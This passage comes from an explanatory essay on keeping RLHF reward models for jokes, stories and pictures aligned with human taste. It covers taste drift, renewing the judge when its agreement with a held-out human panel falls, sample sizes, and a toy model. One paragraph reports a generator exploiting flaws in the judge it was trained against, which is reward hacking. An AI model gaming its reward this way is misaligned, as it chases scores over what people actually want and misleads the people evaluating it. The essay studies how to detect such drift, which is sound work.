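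People's taste can also change because of what the generator produces. *Verbalized Sampling* cites psychological research on the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered often. Millions of people now read AI prose and see AI pictures, so some may be learning to like the style. This is plausible, but the study did not measure it. Others may be getting tired of the style.

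If people's tastes change, a shrinking gap between the judge's scores and human ratings is hard to interpret. The judge may have learned what people like, or people may have learned to like what the judge rewards. New ratings alone can't distinguish these cases, so it is useful to keep old ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes a set of 16,038 human comparisons from a public voting site and notes that researchers can repeat the collection to capture changing preferences. But if they use newer models, the answers will change too. Asking new people to compare the old pairs of answers would separate changes in taste from changes in the answers.

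### Renewing when agreement falls

Engineers could renew the judge when it needs new ratings rather than on a fixed schedule. To do this, they could regularly check it against a panel of people whose ratings never enter training, and renew it when agreement falls. Mao and colleagues used a similar trigger to retrain their image judge, but it relied on reference pictures instead of a human panel.

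In the toy model, renewing the judge when the shared error passes a threshold limits that error better than renewing equally often on a fixed schedule. If engineers could measure the shared error exactly and halved the judge's error whenever the shared error passed 0.3, they would renew about every 13 rounds on average, and the shared error would seldom go far above 0.3. If they renewed every 13 rounds instead, the shared error just before renewal would typically be about 0.35, and about one time in 20 it would exceed 0.69.

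The judge's error is hard to measure. *Llama 2* describes holding out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, which would be a sensible size for a panel test. Suppose a judge's agreement with the panel falls from 70 to 65 percent between two tests on different pairs. With 1,000 pairs in each test, a typical chance difference is about 2 points, so the fall is unlikely to be noise. With 100 pairs, it is nearly 7 points, so the same fall could easily be noise.

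Agreement can also fall because the task gets harder. Bai and colleagues found that their final judge matched human choices 74 percent of the time on replies from early models, 70 percent on replies that an early judge had selected, and 67 percent on replies from the weekly cycle. They thought the decline occurred because better replies are harder to tell apart. Meta's figures fit this explanation. Its helpfulness judge agreed with people 81 percent of the time when they found one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent when they saw almost no difference.

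A trigger should therefore compare how often the judge agrees with the panel to how often the panel's members agree with one another on the same pairs. If both rates fall together, the jokes have probably become harder to rank. If only the judge's rate falls, the judge needs new ratings. The panel could also re-rate a fixed set of old jokes. If a frozen judge agreed with the panel less and less on those jokes, the panel's taste would probably have changed. Some panel members should be new each time, since people who read hundreds of the generator's jokes may get used to them.

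Bai and colleagues used a cheaper check that could serve between panel tests. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a judge on each half, and used only one of the judges to train a generator. The two judges' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the judge used in training gave the generator higher average scores than the other judge, a sign that the generator was exploiting flaws particular to the first. But both judges learned from the same kind of raters at about the same time, so this check would miss any bias the raters shared and any later change in taste.

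None of these experiments shows how often to renew a judge of jokes, stories or pictures. Anthropic and Meta each reported one schedule, and Wolf and colleagues gave every round the same length. Rentschler and Roberts varied the share of true answers in arithmetic, and Lu and colleagues varied the time between resets in a game about describing objects. To test the interval, researchers could train several caption generators, each with 12,000 human ratings spread over 12, six or three renewals of its judge. The regular panel and people who had never seen the generators' work would then both need to rate the captions, to show whether a generator had moved toward people's taste or the panel's taste had shifted toward the generator's captions.
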